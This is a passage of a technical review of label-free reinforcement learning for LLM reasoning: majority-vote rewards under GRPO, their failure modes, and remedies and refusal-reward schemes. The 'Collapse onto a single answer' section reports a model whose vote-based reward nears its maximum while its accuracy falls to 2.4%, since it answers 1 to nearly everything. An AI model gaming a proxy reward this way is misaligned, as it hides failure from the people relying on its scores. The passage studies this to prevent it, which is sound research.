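Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, work out what GRPO does with these scores. If the vote share is v, the mean score is v and the standard deviation is √(v(1 − v)), so each majority chain gets an advantage of

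(1 − v) / √(v(1 − v)) = √((1 − v)/v).

When chains are rewarded for matching the most common answer, GRPO gives each matching chain an advantage of 1.73 if the answer's vote share is 0.25, three times the 0.58 it gives at a share of 0.75. With eight chains, the matching chains' advantages have the same total at both shares, because two chains at 1.73 add up to as much as six at 0.58. An answer with a small vote share is more likely to be wrong, but GRPO doesn't give it less total weight.

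The same formula applies when training uses an answer key, with the success rate in place of v. In that case, a strong push helps the model learn from a rare right answer. When votes are the labels, the strong push may go to a wrong answer that happened to come up twice.

If seven of eight chains share a mistake, the one correct chain gets an advantage of −2.65, so training makes its answer less likely. If all eight share the mistake, every advantage is zero and training leaves the error unchanged. Training on votes therefore can't correct a self-consistent error, and it can make a frequent error self-consistent.

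### Collapse onto a single answer

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed this process until it failed. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH training set, with eight chains per problem of up to 3,072 tokens each. Under majority voting, the model eventually answered 1 to nearly every problem. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, close to the maximum of 2, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1.

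Their explanation has four steps:

1. Each update raises the model's preference for the majority answer, whether or not that answer is right.
2. Part of this preference is common to all questions, so an answer that wins often on some questions becomes more likely on others too.
3. The KL penalty adds up over tokens. Changing a few answer tokens costs much less than changing hundreds of reasoning tokens.
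4. Once every chain gives the same answer, all advantages are zero and the model stops learning from the votes.

The proof treats the model's answer as a single choice from a list and mostly leaves out the KL penalty, but the measurements fit the proof. The answer tokens moved away from the original model much faster than the reasoning did. In one example, the model correctly found two asymptotes at −2/3 and −1, added them to get −5/3, and then gave 1 as its final answer.

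This failure is the counterpart of the collapse into refusal, and it is equally hard to detect from the reward. It also makes a decline rule useless, because the top answer to every question ends up with a vote share of 1.

Agreement can lose its value well before that point. Ye and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B on test questions, using the model's own votes. Before training, it solved seven of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once in 16 tries. Afterwards, it solved two of them on every try and the other 28 on none. Its average accuracy barely changed, from 6.9% to 6.7%. Ye and colleagues don't report how often the wrong answers to each problem matched, but the training rewarded matching answers even when they were wrong.

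A stronger starting model delays the drop in accuracy. Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 76.3% to 79.8% on held-out MATH problems under majority voting, then fell to 75.1% by the end of ten passes through the training data.

### Keeping the reward away from the answer tokens

Ye and colleagues prevent the collapse by leaving the answer tokens out of the update. The vote still determines the reward, but the reward affects only the reasoning and the formatting around the answer. They also replace the all-or-nothing reward with the share of votes that each chain's answer received. To get more votes with little extra computation, they show the model pairs of its own solutions and ask for a short final answer.

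With this method, the 14B model finished at 80.3%. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for majority voting at its best checkpoint and 43.9% for training with real answers. Giving the answer tokens a quarter of the usual update was still safe, but accuracy declined gradually when they received half and collapsed quickly when they received three-quarters.

Sampling more chains did not make up for leaving out the extra comparisons. Without them, increasing the number of chains from eight to 64 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base left average accuracy at 34.4% and made each step take five times as long.

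### Withholding the label when votes are scattered

Yan and colleagues give a positive label only to the most common answer, and only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the second most common answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. Even when no answer gets a positive label, an answer with less than 12.5% of the votes gets a negative one if the model's uncertainty was at least average while generating the chains that led to it.

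If the answers from 32 chains split 11, 9, 7, 3 and 2, the most common answer has only 34% of the votes, so it gets no label, while the two rarest may get negative ones. These penalties are small, about −0.03 and −0.06, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also small. If both answers are penalised, their chains get advantages of about −1.4 and −3.3, ignoring a small further adjustment for uncertainty. On a hard question, one of these rare answers may be correct, and only the uncertainty condition can prevent it from being penalised.

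With 32 votes per question, the method raised Qwen2.5-3B's average over five benchmarks from 33.1% under TTRL to 34.7%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average rose from 41.6% to 49.3%, but most of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva, where TTRL peaked at 14.5% before its accuracy fell. Without Minerva, the gain is under three points.

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) penalises questions with low agreement, along with overconfident chains, and uses the whole distribution of answers instead of only the majority. The low-agreement penalty is the same for every chain in a group, so it has to be applied after GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which would otherwise cancel it. Yu and colleagues report accuracy close to that of training with real answers. Their largest gain, on the 2025 AIME, was 140.7% relative to the starting score.

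Yan and colleagues compare their method with RESTRAIN on Llama-3.1-8B, using RESTRAIN's published figures. Their method scores 21.9% on the 2024 AIME and 36.1% on AMC problems, while RESTRAIN scores 16.7% and 40.0%. Neither is clearly better, but both improve on TTRL's 10.0% and 32.3%.

### Checking the majority answer another way

Both of those remedies rely on the majority's size, so a large wrong majority still passes. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to test the majority answer. The chains that gave that answer earn a point if the proof succeeds and score below the rest if it doesn't.

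A failed proof doesn't show that the answer is wrong, since the system may have translated the problem badly or run out of time. In the earlier example, where five of eight chains end in 42, majority voting favours those five. After a failed proof, JURY-RL gives every chain exactly the opposite of its advantage under majority voting, so the model learns to avoid 42 even if 42 is correct. The method also works only for questions that a program can translate into a formal statement.

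*Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second vote instead. The researchers take a temporary copy of the model and train it for one step to make its most confident tokens less likely. Then they sample again and choose the answer whose two vote shares have the highest harmonic mean. If 42 gets 60% of the first vote but 10% of the second, its score is 0.17. If 44 gets 30% and 40%, its score is 0.34, so 44 becomes the label.

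This raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on eight benchmarks from 50.2% under TTRL to 50.9%, compared with 53.5% when training used real answers. The second vote comes from almost the same model, so it probably won't correct a misconception that doesn't depend on wording.

### A withheld label is not a refusal

Yan and colleagues write that their method "abstains" when votes are scattered, meaning that the training program doesn't label any answer as correct. In the example with 32 chains, every chain still gives an answer, and the trained model would also give one if a user asked it the same question. To teach the model to refuse, the program would have to reward "I don't know" on such questions, much as FiSCoRe rewards "unsure".

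Withholding labels could still help a decline rule that uses votes after training. If training doesn't push the model towards a top answer with only a third of the votes, the answers may stay scattered, leaving the vote share low enough for the model to decline. The penalties on rare answers work against this by moving probability towards more common ones. The effect on declining is therefore uncertain, and the main results of these methods concern accuracy.

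### Teaching a model to state its sampled consistency

Training can teach a model to report in one run what repeated sampling would have found, rather than change which answers it gives. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, using a publicly preregistered analysis plan. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and set a confidence target for each question, from 5% if no answers were correct to 95% if all ten were. Cacioli then trained the model to write its most common answer followed by the target.

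The registered plan failed. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The cause was a filter, meant to avoid training on false answers, that kept only questions whose most common answer was right. It removed 893 questions, including all 729 with no right answers. Most of the remaining 1,107 had a target confidence of 95%, so the model learned to output 95% every time.

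In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli removed the filter. The AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 of a score based on the model's next-token probabilities. Shuffling the targets among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the model had learned more than a format. But its stated confidence was almost always 5% or 95%. Answering only at 95% would give a coverage of about 0.5 and a selective risk of 23%. Accuracy was about 50% both with and without the filter, so training on false answers doesn't seem to explain the drop. The result comes from one small model and a single training run, and needs a planned replication.

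Despite the paper's title, the target was a success rate, not agreement. Ten samples that all give the same wrong year get a target of 5%, and setting that target requires TriviaQA's reference answers. The AUROC of 0.999 that the paper reports for ten samples also depends on reference answers, because the score behind it counts right answers on the test questions themselves. No deployed system could compute that score, so the AUROC isn't a fair ceiling for what a vote could achieve. The experiment shows that a model can learn to predict its success rate to some extent, but it doesn't test whether a model can learn to predict agreement among its samples, or whether that would be useful.

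### Group size and the reward for declining

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, also take their signal from a group of sampled answers, and they too need the answer key. Their method sets the reward for declining according to how strongly the group suggests that the model can't answer the question. Let C be the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones, leaving out refusals. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, the model's success rate when it answers has a Beta distribution with parameters C + 1 and W + 1. With q as the probability that this rate is below 0.5, each refusal earns

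0.5 × (2q − 1).

A refusal earns a reward between −0.5 and 0.5. A right answer earns up to 1 and a wrong answer earns −1 or less, with a further deduction when the model's token probabilities don't match the outcome.

The number of answers determines how certain the estimate is. In each row of the table, a quarter of the answers are right.

| Answers in the group | Right | q | Reward for declining |
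|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 28 | 7 | 0.996 | 0.50 |

TIAR, described earlier, would treat all three rows the same because it uses only the proportion. If every answer in a group is a refusal, they all get a reward of 0, so the method can't get a model that has already stopped answering to start again.

The tests used Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with five retrieved passages per question and answers of at most 16 tokens. For Llama, increasing the group size from 4 to 32 raised accuracy on the questions it answered by 10.6 percentage points on Natural Questions, 5.1 on TriviaQA and 4.7 on HotpotQA. Increasing it to 64 added little or nothing. A larger group also gives GRPO a steadier mean and standard deviation, so the better estimate of q may account for only part of the gain.

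The improvement over a fixed reward depends on the model. On Natural Questions, Llama trained with CalibraRL answered 39% of the questions with a selective risk of 31%, while Llama trained with TruthRL's reward answered 53% with a risk of 37%. About half of the extra answers under TruthRL were right, so the two methods score about the same if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. Qwen did better with CalibraRL on all three sets. Replacing only the adaptive reward for declining with a fixed zero lowered average accuracy on answered questions by 1.6 percentage points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen, and each figure comes from a single training run.

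### Long chains and refusals together

FiSCoRe and CalibraRL train models to decline, but on answers of at most 64 and 16 tokens, respectively. Ye et al. and Yan et al. let their models reason for up to 3,072 tokens but don't reward declining. The missing experiment would reward a model for declining when its own long chains disagree.

One obstacle is the number of tokens that sampling requires. Sampling ten answers to each of FiSCoRe's 15,000 training questions takes at most 9.6 million tokens. DeepSeek-R1-8B uses 9,800 tokens per chain on GPQA Diamond, and at that length the same number of chains would take about 1.5 billion tokens.

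The results from short answers may not carry over to long reasoning either. Long reasoning leaves fewer wrong answers, but Althoubi found that the remaining ones coincide more often. A larger share of wrong answers could then reach five out of ten samples, the threshold at which FiSCoRe's rule rewards the model for saying "sure". This could be tested by comparing the error rate among unanimous votes before and after training, on held-out questions with known answers. If that rate rose, training would have made agreement a less reliable signal, even if the model declined more often overall.
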